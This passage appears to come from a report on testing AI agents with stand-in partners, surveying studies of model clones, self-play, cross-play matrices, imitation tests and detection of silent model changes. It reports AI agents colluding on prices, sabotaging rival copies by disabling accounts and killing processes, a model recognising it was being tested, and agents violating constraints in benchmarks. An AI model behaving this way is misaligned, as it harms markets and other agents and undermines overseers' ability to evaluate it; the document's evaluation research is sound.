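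The change can also be for the better. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. Under one privacy attack, the distilled models leaked information 50 percent of the time and the ordinary ones 97 percent. On harmless prompts, though, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often. A tester needs to know how closely a distilled model's behaviour matches its teacher's, which these comparisons don't measure. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distilled models usually check task ability but not whether safety behaviour carries over.

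A clone can imitate routine behaviour very well. Oderinwale compared a coding agent trained on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude itself and found a divergence of 0.25, about half the divergence between model generations or harnesses. But the clone's actions were less varied than Claude's, so some of the less common ones probably became even rarer. A clone of the selling agent may therefore be good enough for estimating typical prices but not for showing that the buyer never leaks.

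Some providers' terms restrict training on their models' outputs, so a company should check the terms for the model behind the seller as well as asking the vendor for permission.

### When a relative is the better choice

If the company knows which model the seller runs on but cannot use that version, it can use an older or smaller relative, or an open-weight model from the same developer. Such a model needs no recordings. It has also been through some of the same developer's safety training, so it may respond realistically to situations that never came up in the recordings. A relative is therefore better than a clone when recordings are scarce and the company cares about rare behaviour, as long as the relative behaves like the seller's model.

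Versions of one model family sometimes differ considerably in how often they misbehave. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour rose by 22.8 percentage points from one Grok model to its successor and by 14.9 points between two GPT models. For several other families, including Claude Opus, any change was too small to distinguish from chance, but 40 scenarios are too few to show that the versions were equally safe.

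Other comparisons found that some newer models were safer. Jia and colleagues judged more than 70 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's runs unsafe, but a substantially smaller share of Gemini 3 Flash's. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reported that attacks succeeded more often on newer GPT and Claude models than on their predecessors, but less often on newer Pixtral and Qwen models. Claude was still the safest of the four families in both generations, and Pixtral the least safe. An older version may therefore indicate roughly how safe a model family is without reliably predicting its successor's failure rate.

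Using a smaller model from the same family raises the same problem. Jia and colleagues found rates of unsafe behavior below 10 percent for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In Anthropic's marketplace, however, Haiku agents bargained less successfully than Opus agents. A smaller model could therefore be a fair substitute for testing whether a seller oversteps its authority but a poor one for testing how hard it pushes on price.

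Published safety scores are not enough to show that two versions behave alike. In its report on Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic withheld full results from tests of blackmail and similar acts because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a broader search through simulated deployments still found other concerning behaviour. Two versions could score very differently on a well-known test but behave similarly in a laptop negotiation, or the reverse.

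Open-weight models are not consistently less safe than closed ones. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the open-weight Llama 3.3 had the highest unsafe rate of all 12 models, at over 80 percent, but the open-weight GLM-5.1 had a lower rate than every closed model outside the Claude family. For a tester, the main advantage of open weights is that a downloaded copy stays the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update the models they host without changing the models' names. A stand-in that matched the seller's model in March may therefore no longer match it in June. To detect such changes, the paper first compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. It also measures different kinds of behaviour separately, because a single overall score would have missed a change that affected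 only some of them. In the laptop example, the company should check separately how often the stand-in asks about the budget, sets deadlines and makes concessions, and repeat the check whenever either model might have changed.

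## Using a copy of the tested model as its partner

Another copy of the buying agent's model is one of the easiest stand-ins to set up, because the company already uses that model and only has to write new instructions. Ko and Geiping (2026) note in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* that nearly all earlier studies of how language models sway each other in discussion also used identical copies.

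Copies are unusual partners because their shared habits let them coordinate without communicating. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 Claude agents began building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work in a shared code project, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop".

If a model picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two copies choosing independently will match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. A copy paired with a different model, which picks option $i$ with probability $q_i$, will match it with probability $\sum_i p_i q_i$. If Claude picks one name 60 percent of the time, two copies will match at least 36 percent of the time. If another model picked that name 5 percent of the time and shared no other names with Claude, a mixed pair would match only 3 percent of the time.

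Copies also share blind spots, so they tend to fail together. Suppose two agents check every invoice for fraud and each misses 10 percent of the false ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of false invoices get past both, but if they run on the same model and miss the same invoices, 10 percent do. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) reports a small case of this in Chameleon, a party game. Players who know a secret word give clues that show they know it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't. In one game the word was "sleet", and all four copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave "sleet" as their clue.

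In the laptop negotiation, a blind spot shared by both copies could hide a leak. As a buyer, the model might never guard against a seller that tries one price after another to find its limit. If the model also never tries this as a seller, a test with two copies will not reveal the leak.

### Hanabi, Overcooked and arbitrary conventions

Researchers in cooperative AI ran into this problem with agents that learned games by playing against themselves. One such game is Hanabi, a card game scored out of 25 in which teammates see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that early trained agents scored about 24 in two-player self-play but did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Its source for this is the 2020 paper by Hu and colleagues that introduced the Other-Play training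 method.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) report in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that agents trained with one standard method averaged 24.5 when paired with copies of themselves. The agents averaged 15.6 with partners from other runs of the same training program, which differed only in their random numbers, and 4.0 with a hobbyists' bot that follows human players' conventions.

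Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues studied in 2019, is a game about cooking and delivering meals together. In one kitchen of a later version, Overcooked V2, self-play agents averaged 145 points with themselves and −81 with agents from other training runs. (Scores can be negative because a wrong delivery costs points.)

A much simpler game shows how this happens. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Cat & Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10.

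If both players take "on" to mean the same animal, whether cat or dog, they score 10 every time. Two players who have never agreed on a meaning would do better to remove the wall, which guarantees a score of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with a copy of itself. When it played with GPT-5.2, it turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed dog.

Pairing a model with a copy of itself doesn't guarantee success either. Several models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so even a copy couldn't work out the animal from the light. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, did choose to remove the wall.

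Other-Play was an early attempt to train agents out of such habits. It uses a game's symmetries to discourage conventions that would work just as well reversed. Swapping "on" and "off" leaves Cat & Dog unchanged, so an agent trained this way can't rely on either meaning and has to remove the wall. It scores 5 with itself instead of 10, but it also scores 5 with a stranger, where a mismatched convention would have lost 10 points.

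### How to read a cross-play matrix

Testers can measure how much the partner matters by running every model in each role with every other model and putting the results in a table called a cross-play matrix. All cells should use the same scenarios and number of runs. The invented matrix below shows how often the buyer reveals its limit in the laptop negotiation.

| | Seller runs on X | Seller runs on Y |
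|---|---|---|
| Buyer runs on X | 2% | 8% |
| Buyer runs on Y | 7% | 5% |

The self-play results are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. A company whose buying agent runs on X would measure a leak rate of 2 percent with a copy, but the rate would be 8 percent if the real seller ran on Y. Self-play also makes X look like the safer model for a buyer, but against a seller on Y, a buyer on Y leaks less than one on X.

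The gap between 2 and 8 percent could have two causes. Y may simply be a pushier seller, or X may leak less when it deals with its own copy. The full matrix can separate them, if we assume that the effects of buyer, seller and shared model simply add up. The effect of sharing a model is then

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{XX} + r_{YY} - r_{XY} - r_{YX}\right),$$

where the first letter stands for the buyer's model and the second for the seller's. Each model appears once as buyer and once as seller among the cells with a plus sign, and again among those with a minus sign, so its general leakiness and pushiness cancel out. Here $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 5 - 8 - 7) = -4$ percentage points. Of the 6-point gap, 4 points come from the shared model and 2 from Y being a pushier seller.

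Even with 300 negotiations per cell, or 1,200 in all, this estimate would be uncertain by about 2.6 points either way. A company that only wants to know how its own agent does with various sellers can skip the second row, but then it can't tell why the results differ.

In SocialGym's Werewolves game, a few hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the villagers. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of games against the other models in the tournament but only 37 percent against copies of itself. The copies may have been better at seeing through its tricks, but the win rates alone don't establish that.

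But GPT-5-mini was also the highest-rated of the ten models, so in self-play its werewolves faced unusually good villagers. Its villagers cast 77 percent of their daytime votes for a werewolf, compared with 16 percent for the weakest model's villagers. In one set of games with other models, its villagers won 96 percent of the time. Werewolves can't win 89 percent of the same games that villagers win 96 percent of, so at least one of these figures had to fall in self-play. The opponent's skill could explain most of the gap.

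He and colleagues also checked whether a model's rating depended on which other models it played. They calculated separate ratings against strong, middling and weak opponents. These differed from the overall rating by 8 points on average, while the best and worst models were 200 points apart. Once skill was accounted for, the choice of opponent mattered little. However, the check didn't include self-play, and it measured winning, which may depend on the partner differently than leaking does.

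Whatever the cause, a tester who paired GPT-5-mini only with copies of itself would have underestimated how well it can deceive other agents. Its deception failed in most of those games but nearly always worked with the other models.

### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's experiments are among the most detailed on groups of copies, and they show that similar behaviour can cause several kinds of harm. In one, Claude agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. The agents could talk to one another, but they settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their overall rewards.

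In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity. Those with no other way to coordinate set up programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 of them. A group in which a few agents were more patient might have got more work done.

The agents also colluded on prices. Between three and eight of them sold goods with the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not communicate directly, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board.

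This last finding may carry over to groups of different models better than the synchronised defection, because any seller that can see a rival's price can copy it, whatever model it runs on. Defecting at the same moment probably depends more on reasoning alike. Testing this would require running both games with mixed groups. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different backgrounds and "won't all be Claudes".

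The same caution applies to a conflict scenario that Anthropic ran 120 times for each model. Three copies of the model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage each other, for instance by disabling accounts and killing rival processes. Mythos 5 copies reached a truce in 98 percent of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing out the others or never settled.

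With 120 runs, the result for three copies of Mythos 5 is fairly precise, but it doesn't show what would happen if Sonnet 4.6 replaced one of them. A truce required all three agents to agree, so one agent that kept fighting could have prevented it. A developer that tested only copies of Mythos 5 would therefore have good evidence that they make peace with each other, but little evidence of how they would fare in a mixed group.

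### Debates between different models

Ko and Geiping compared self-play with mixed pairs directly. Two agents debated each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one in favour and one against. Ko and Geiping then turned each message into a list of 384 numbers, so that messages with similar content and style lay close together. When a model debated itself, its last messages ended up in a different region from those of the other models.

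In mixed debates, the two models usually moved towards each other. Across 17 pairings, their final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer together than in self-play. The figure was 68 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, but Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart.

Some models were also influenced more than others. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 percent of the way from where it ended in self-play towards where its partner ended in self-play, while Claude Haiku moved only 27 percent. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more as well. Testing with a copy is therefore a poorer guide to how an easily influenced model behaves, because its behaviour depends more on its partner.

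A tester could not predict a mixed debate by taking a point between the two self-play results either, because the final messages also moved off the line between the two models' endpoints, by about 0.8 times the distance between those endpoints. Part of this shift is probably ordinary variation between runs, but some may be behaviour that neither model shows with its own copy.

Self-play can also exaggerate a tendency that would stay mild with another partner. Ko and Geiping describe an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. Two copies of an agreeable buying agent could become friendlier with every message, so the company would learn little about how its agent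 handles a seller who stays firm.

Some evidence suggests that conversations between copies are narrower in general. Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, had eight small open models talk in all possible pairings and found that vocabulary was generally less varied when a model talked to a copy of itself. These studies show that the partner changes the conversation, but they measured wording and style, not how often the change would lead to harm.

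### When agents work well with strangers

In other experiments, language-model agents coped with unfamiliar partners much better than the early trained agents did. Ramesh and colleagues formed Hanabi teams of two to five players, each with one Grok 3 Mini agent and the rest o4-mini agents. All-Grok 3 Mini teams averaged 14.9 points, all-o4-mini teams averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. Even in five-player teams, where Grok 3 Mini took only a fifth of the turns, it raised the score by about 1.7 points.

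Ramesh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because it covers only one pair of models. If the pattern holds more widely, two self-play scores would give a range for the mixed score. This range would seldom help the laptop company, because if the company could run two copies of the real seller together, it could probably also run the seller with the buying agent.

The results of Chirra and colleagues are stronger. They asked coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs, to write a program that plays a cooperative game. Each agent had two hours to test its program in self-play and improve it. The finished program then played without help from the language model. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

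In the kitchen where self-play agents had fallen from 145 to −81, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 161 when paired with themselves and 155 when paired with programs from its other runs. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 174 and 172. In Overcooked V2 and the card game Yokai, pairs of programs from different companies' models outscored the best earlier training methods, even though those methods' agents only had to work with agents trained in the same way. The highest scores came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.

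The programs weren't simply repeating solutions the models had memorised. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens when asked about them, and the programs also did well in two newly designed ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol's Hanabi programs scored lower with other partners, averaging 21.9 with themselves, 18.7 with Sol's other programs and 7.4 with the hobbyists' bot.

### Why the partner matters more in some tasks

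These results differ partly because the agents had different goals. Chirra and colleagues told their coding agents that the partner would be an unknown program and warned them against private conventions. When the researchers instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Greater ability evidently helps an agent specialise in working with itself as well as with strangers. Self-play is therefore likely to overstate how well agents work with unfamiliar partners when developers have trained the agents together or tuned their instructions until copies cooperate well.

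It also matters whether players can work out the right action from the task itself. In Cat & Dog, nothing indicates which animal the light stands for, so partners need to share a habit. In a kitchen, a player can often see which ingredient the other has put in the pot and respond to it. Agents can also use written rules in place of shared habits. Claude Fable 5.1's Hanabi programs averaged 14.9 when paired with the hobbyists' bot, but 20.3 when the model had a description of the bot's conventions. The bot scores 21.1 when paired with itself.

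Shared habits help most when agents need to do the same thing and can hurt when agents need to do different things. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), using about 53,000 games in which copies of the same model each made a single choice without communicating. They changed the order of the options so that a preference for the first one listed wouldn't look like coordination. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is a standard result for players who can't coordinate, and −1 is the worst.

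Most of the 13 models scored above 0 when both players had to choose the same action. When the players had to choose different actions, several open models scored below −0.5 because the copies kept making the same choice. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the standard result in nearly every type of game. The agents knew that their partner ran on the same model, which may have affected how they played.

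These results suggest that a self-play test will tend to overestimate how well agents work together when they must make the same choice, such as when sellers tacitly settle on a common price, and underestimate how well they share something that only a few can use at once, like the overloaded job queue. In a contest, the error depends mainly on whether the copy is stronger or weaker than the real opponent.

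The laptop negotiation is mostly competitive. A price or a deadline means much the same to any model, and each side sees the other's reaction 30 times, so a lack of shared conventions is unlikely to distort the result much. The bigger risks are that the copy is a less skilful seller than the vendor's agent, or that it never tries the tactics the tested model is weak against. Instructing the copy to bargain harder may not fix either problem, since such instructions had no significant effect on prices in Anthropic's marketplace.

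The company can check for both by running the same scenarios with one or two capable models from other developers as the seller. If the buying agent leaks much more often with them, the copy is too easy an opponent, and the company needs a wider range of partners. If the leak rates are similar, it can use the copy for routine retesting with more confidence, as long as it repeats the comparison whenever it changes the buying agent's model.

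## Testing whether the stand-in can be told apart from the original

Once a company has a stand-in for the selling agent, it can check whether anyone can tell the two apart. Alan Turing proposed a test of this kind in 1950 for machines that imitate people. Mitropolsky and colleagues extended it to any pair of agents in their Generalized Turing Test.

### How the Generalized Turing Test works

Suppose we instruct one model to imitate a target model, B, and use a copy of B as the judge. A coin toss decides whether the judge talks to the imitator or to another copy of B. The judge can ask anything, and then has to say whether the model it talked to is another copy of B.

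If the judge accepts real copies of B with probability $q$ and the imitator with probability $f$, its verdict is right with probability $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-f)$. Guessing would be right half the time, so the judge's advantage over chance is

$$d = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-f) - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12(q-f).$$

The imitator passes if $d$ is no larger than a small threshold that the testers choose.

The advantage accounts for judges that tend to label everything an imitation. As a judge, GPT-5.4 detected Gemini 3.1 Pro's imitation in 36 of 38 trials but recognised its own copies in only 7 of 39, so its advantage was 6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 detected Gemini's imitation in only 22 of 40 trials but recognised its own copies in 39 of 40, so its advantage was 26 points.

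The test has two main variants. In one, the imitator first questions a specimen, a fresh copy of B. It isn't allowed to do this during the test, because it could then forward every question to the specimen. In the other, the judge is an outside model that is neither the imitator nor the target. The laptop company would need an outside judge, because it can't instruct another vendor's selling agent to grade imitations of itself.

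### Results with nine models

Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 trials of the basic test with nine models, and another 945 in which the imitator could question a specimen. The fooling score below is the share of trials in which a model passed as one of the other eight. The distinguishing score is how often a model was right when it acted as judge. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Model | Fooling score | Fooling score with a specimen | Distinguishing score |
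|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

GPT-5.4 was the best imitator by a wide margin. Opus classified it as another Opus in all 40 of their trials. The average of a model's two scores roughly matched its rank on public leaderboards, so a company that wants a prompted emulation should probably start with a capable model.

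Questioning a specimen changed the average scores little, but it changed the scores of some pairs a lot. In a smaller experiment that limited the number of questions, one question was enough for Gemini to imitate Opus successfully every time. For other pairs, the specimen made the imitation worse. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from such pairs and found that the imitator had sometimes caricatured the specimen by reducing its style to a checklist or a few slogans. An emulation of the selling agent could go wrong in the same way if it repeated the seller's favourite phrases in every message.

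### Why passing is weak evidence for a safety test

Whether an imitation passes depends heavily on which model judges it. As outside judges, DeepSeek accepted 96 percent of Opus's imitations of other models, while Gemini accepted 3 percent. These figures come from small samples, and Gemini accepted hardly any imitations by any model.

Detection also depends on what the judge pays attention to. When Opus was told to ignore identity and style and to ask at least one question that tested ability, it caught Gemini's imitation in only 1 of 25 trials. When also told to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught 5 of 25. Opus had apparently been recognising the imitation mostly by its manner, which may have little to do with whether a seller can get a buyer to reveal its limit.

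Mitropolsky and colleagues use a password example to show how a test can measure something irrelevant. Suppose every copy of B has the same password in its configuration and, as a judge, asks for it. An imitator that has never met B will fail, however well it otherwise behaves like B. An imitator that can question a specimen can ask for the password and pass perfectly. If the selling agents shared such a password, a stand-in that knew it would pass even if it conceded far too early, while one that bargained exactly like the real seller would fail without it.

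The conversations were also short. When the judge had exactly one turn, Opus caught Gemini's imitation 40 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent when it had three or more. Gemini caught Opus 20 percent of the time with one turn and between 70 and 80 percent with three to five. Judges in the main experiment could take up to 40 turns, but none took more than ten. The real seller sends 30 messages, so the judges would never see a tactic that it uses only late in a negotiation.

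Nearly nine in ten conversations contained a question about identity or style, and about six in ten contained one about subjects such as mathematics, coding or facts. These questions don't put the imitator under the pressure of a real negotiation. A judge could come closer by playing the buyer for 30 messages before giving its verdict.

Even then, a pass would not limit the error in the leak rate. The error bound requires an upper limit on the total variation distance between conversations with the real agent and with the imitator, and this test can only provide a lower one. The judge's verdict is an outcome of the conversation, just as a leak is, so $q-f$ can't exceed that distance. When Opus judged Gemini, $q-f$ was about 0.53, so the distance was probably large. But a small $q-f$ doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better judge might find a difference.

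Testers also can't always infer one pass from two others. Suppose a clone passes as the March version of the seller, and the March version passes as the June version. The clone may still fail to pass as the June version. In such chains among the nine models, with a threshold of zero, the first model passed as the third just under 60 percent of the time. Some of the failures were probably chance, because even a perfect imitator will often score slightly above zero in 25 to 40 trials. Total variation distances can be added to give an upper bound. If the two distances are 0.02 and 0.03, the distance from the clone to the June version is at most 0.05. Since testers rarely know these distances, they should compare the clone directly with the version that the company will face.

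### Comparing samples from two endpoints

Testers can also compare two models without a judge. A provider serves a model at an endpoint, an address where customers send requests. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a standard statistical approach to test whether two endpoints serve the same model. It collects replies to the same prompts from both and checks whether the texts differ more between the endpoints than within each one.

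Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, compare choices of tools instead of text. Each of their 20 requests offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three programs for sending email, and gives no reason to prefer one. They send each request 50 times to both endpoints, with the tools in random order. If $\hat p_{k,a}$ and $\hat q_{k,a}$ are the shares of replies to request $k$ in which the two endpoints chose option $a$, the difference between them over $K$ requests is

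$$T = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_a \left(\hat p_{k,a} - \hat q_{k,a}\right)^2.$$

Even two samples from the same model will differ a little. To find out how much, the test pools the 100 replies to each request, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and recalculates $T$, repeating this 1,000 times. If the original $T$ is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled values, the endpoints count as behaving differently.

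This tool test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. Two text-based tests also separated every pair, but they were much more prone to false alarms when the system prompt changed. System prompts are standing instructions that a provider can put before a user's request. When Wang and colleagues added various system prompts to five otherwise unchanged models, the tool test raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 comparisons, Model Equality Testing in 10 and a test based on word ranks in 8. For three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to set off Model Equality Testing.

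That sensitivity makes some detected differences hard to interpret. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing on resellers of well-known models and found that many endpoints differed from the official ones. A company that rents its stand-in from a reseller may therefore get the wrong model, or the right one with a hidden prompt. Of nine third-party endpoints that Wang and colleagues checked, one passed Model Equality Testing and seven passed the tool test.

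The tool test tolerates hidden instructions, which is also a drawback for safety testers. It may confirm that the stand-in and the real seller run on the same base model, but not that they have the same instructions.

The test is also hard for an imitation to pass. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to imitate GPT-4o, first by name, then with a profile of its tool choices and finally with examples. The test detected the imitation every time, and the profile and examples increased the measured difference. The same happened with two versions of GPT-5.4.

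They also trained a small Qwen model on a larger one's replies to 48 requests. The test could no longer distinguish the clone from the larger model on those requests, but it could on 12 new ones. A company that trains a clone of the selling agent should therefore keep some negotiations out of the training data and use them to compare the clone with the original.

### Detecting silent changes

Comparing an endpoint with its own earlier replies can show whether the model behind it has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, do this by sending the single letter "x" and recording the probabilities the model gives to possible first tokens. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes that providers had not announced, 34 of which affected open-weight models.

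Most endpoints do not reveal these probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the output text. They look for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At the lowest randomness setting, the model then sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to its parameters can make it always give the same one. Over 23 days, the method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints. In one of them, confirmed by the provider's public log, the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

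The laptop company could use such a method on its stand-in every day. It could do the same with the seller's model if it knows which endpoint the vendor uses, though it would miss any change to the vendor's instructions and tools. An alarm is a reason to repeat the safety test, but it doesn't mean the leak rate has changed, since new hardware can also set one off.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because a test can miss changes that affect only some replies. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, simulated providers that secretly sent 10 percent of requests to a different model. The paper first adjusted each test to tolerate the ways honest providers vary their settings. Model Equality Testing and another earlier method then detected none of the substitutions in samples of 200 requests. API-TAIL's own method adjusts for shifts that affect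 all the replies, then counts the replies that are still very unlikely for the claimed model. It detected between 33 and 100 percent of cases for the main substitute models.

Rare behavior is even harder to detect. If the real seller makes a certain threat in one message out of 1,000 and the stand-in never does, a sample of 200 of the real seller's messages has an 18 percent chance of containing the threat. No test could find the difference in the other 82 percent of samples.

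### Why matching answers do not establish matching conduct

Giving the stand-in and the real seller the same questionnaire would take much less work. Han and colleagues found that agreeable answers don't predict agreeable behaviour, which suggests that this won't work, but they used broad personality questions, which predict specific actions poorly even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared such questions with ones about the exact task that followed. It tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and sycophancy (giving in to someone else's opinion).

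Answers to the broad questions predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, but answers to the specific ones did better when the task followed in the same conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation between stated intention and behaviour (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) was 0.47. It fell to −0.07 when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier answers had influenced their behaviour. For honesty, the correlation fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53.

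Giving the models personas made their answers more consistent from one conversation to the next, but not their behaviour. If testers use a questionnaire at all, they shouldn't put it at the start of a test negotiation, since the answers could change how the agent bargains.

Other studies found similar gaps. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) built its scenarios directly from the statements in a questionnaire, yet the answers of 25 models predicted their behaviour poorly. The problem also occurs in people. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with each other but only weakly with their risky choices.

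Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why answers and actions might differ. A questionnaire describes a situation in a few sentences and often lists the possible responses. An agent has to find the important facts in a stream of messages and files, choose among many ways to use its tools, and deal with the results. In the laptop example, "Would you pressure a buyer to reveal its budget?" names the issue directly, while in a real negotiation the chance to apply that pressure might only come up among questions about delivery dates. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and whether answers carry over to agents remains an empirical question.

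An agent's stated position can also shift during conversation. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) asked agents for their views on topics such as taxes, then paired them for discussion. Agents with opposing views rarely disagreed outright, and most of their conversations ended in a neutral position. A stand-in that states a firm minimum of $850 may likewise accept less once a buyer pushes back.

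Testers can avoid the problem by comparing what agents do. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 habits, such as whether an agent asks questions before it answers. When they asked 14 of the models to describe their own habits, the descriptions matched the models' most common behaviour for only 51 percent of habits, compared with 33 percent expected from random answers. The recorded habits were much more reliable. A program that compared habit profiles from two separate halves of the tasks could match a model to itself 90 percent of the time.

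Song and colleagues also used these profiles to check imitations. They measured similarity as one minus the average total variation distance across the 23 habits. Gemma 4 12B's similarity to Claude Opus 5 was 0.604 before training on Opus's runs and between 0.601 and 0.607 afterward, depending on the method. Instructions changed some habits but not others. Telling Gemma to use many decorative symbols raised the share of runs in which it did so from 3 to 97 percent, but an instruction about how to handle missing information had no effect. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might learn more.

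The laptop company could build a similar profile from recorded negotiations. It would stop each recording just before one of the seller's messages, have the stand-in write that message several times, and compare its questions, deadlines and concessions with the real seller's. This comparison can't show how accurate the stand-in will be in a full negotiation, where its own messages affect the replies it receives.

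## Testing the stand-in inside the running interaction

Testers have to let a stand-in run to see how it handles the effects of its own actions. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) measured these effects on a small model trained to replace a language-model agent in a market simulation. When the small model received the original agent's recorded analysis at every round, its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the types of decision) was 0.835. When it built on its own earlier outputs within a day, balanced accuracy fell to 0.778. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network of Generalist and Specialist Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar pair of tests for groups that discuss a question. In the closed-loop test, the stand-ins start from the real group's initial beliefs, and everything they see after that comes from their own simulated beliefs. The paper compares the level of consensus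 in the real and simulated groups round by round.

The damage done by small errors depends on how the interaction responds to them. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, uses a standard result for this. Suppose each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$. After $T$ steps, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{T-1}).$$

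If the stand-in adds an error of up to \$1 to the price with each message, and bargaining shrinks the existing error by a tenth each time ($L = 0.9$), the total error never exceeds \$10. After 30 messages, it can reach \$30 with $L = 1$ and about \$164 with $L = 1.1$. Testers can roughly estimate the error added per message ($\varepsilon$) by comparing single messages, but $L$ depends on how both agents react to each other.

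### Four checks on a fitted surrogate

In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari tested fitted surrogates in four stages. Each stage took more resources than the last, and a surrogate that failed one did not go on to the next.

The system is deliberately simple. Seventeen agents start at random points on a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of where the others are relative to it, then chooses to move forward, stay or move back. The agents have no memory, and nobody tells them to gather in one place. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model.

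The text came in three formats: a summary of six numbers and two histograms, which divided the circle into 24 sections and listed the share of agents in each. One histogram labelled the sections by their midpoints and the other by their endpoints. For each format, Ezaki and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate to the choices of GPT-5.4 mini. The surrogates take 15 or 39 numbers describing the other agents' positions, rather than text, and return the probabilities of the three actions.

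The first check is repeatability. The researchers put the same situations to the language model in two separate batches and tested whether a surrogate fitted to one batch could predict the other. In a related experiment with 48 situations from live groups, the model's action probabilities differed between batches by an average total variation distance of 0.092. This variation limits how closely testers can expect a surrogate to match the model, though some of it is chance because each batch had only 16 replies per situation.

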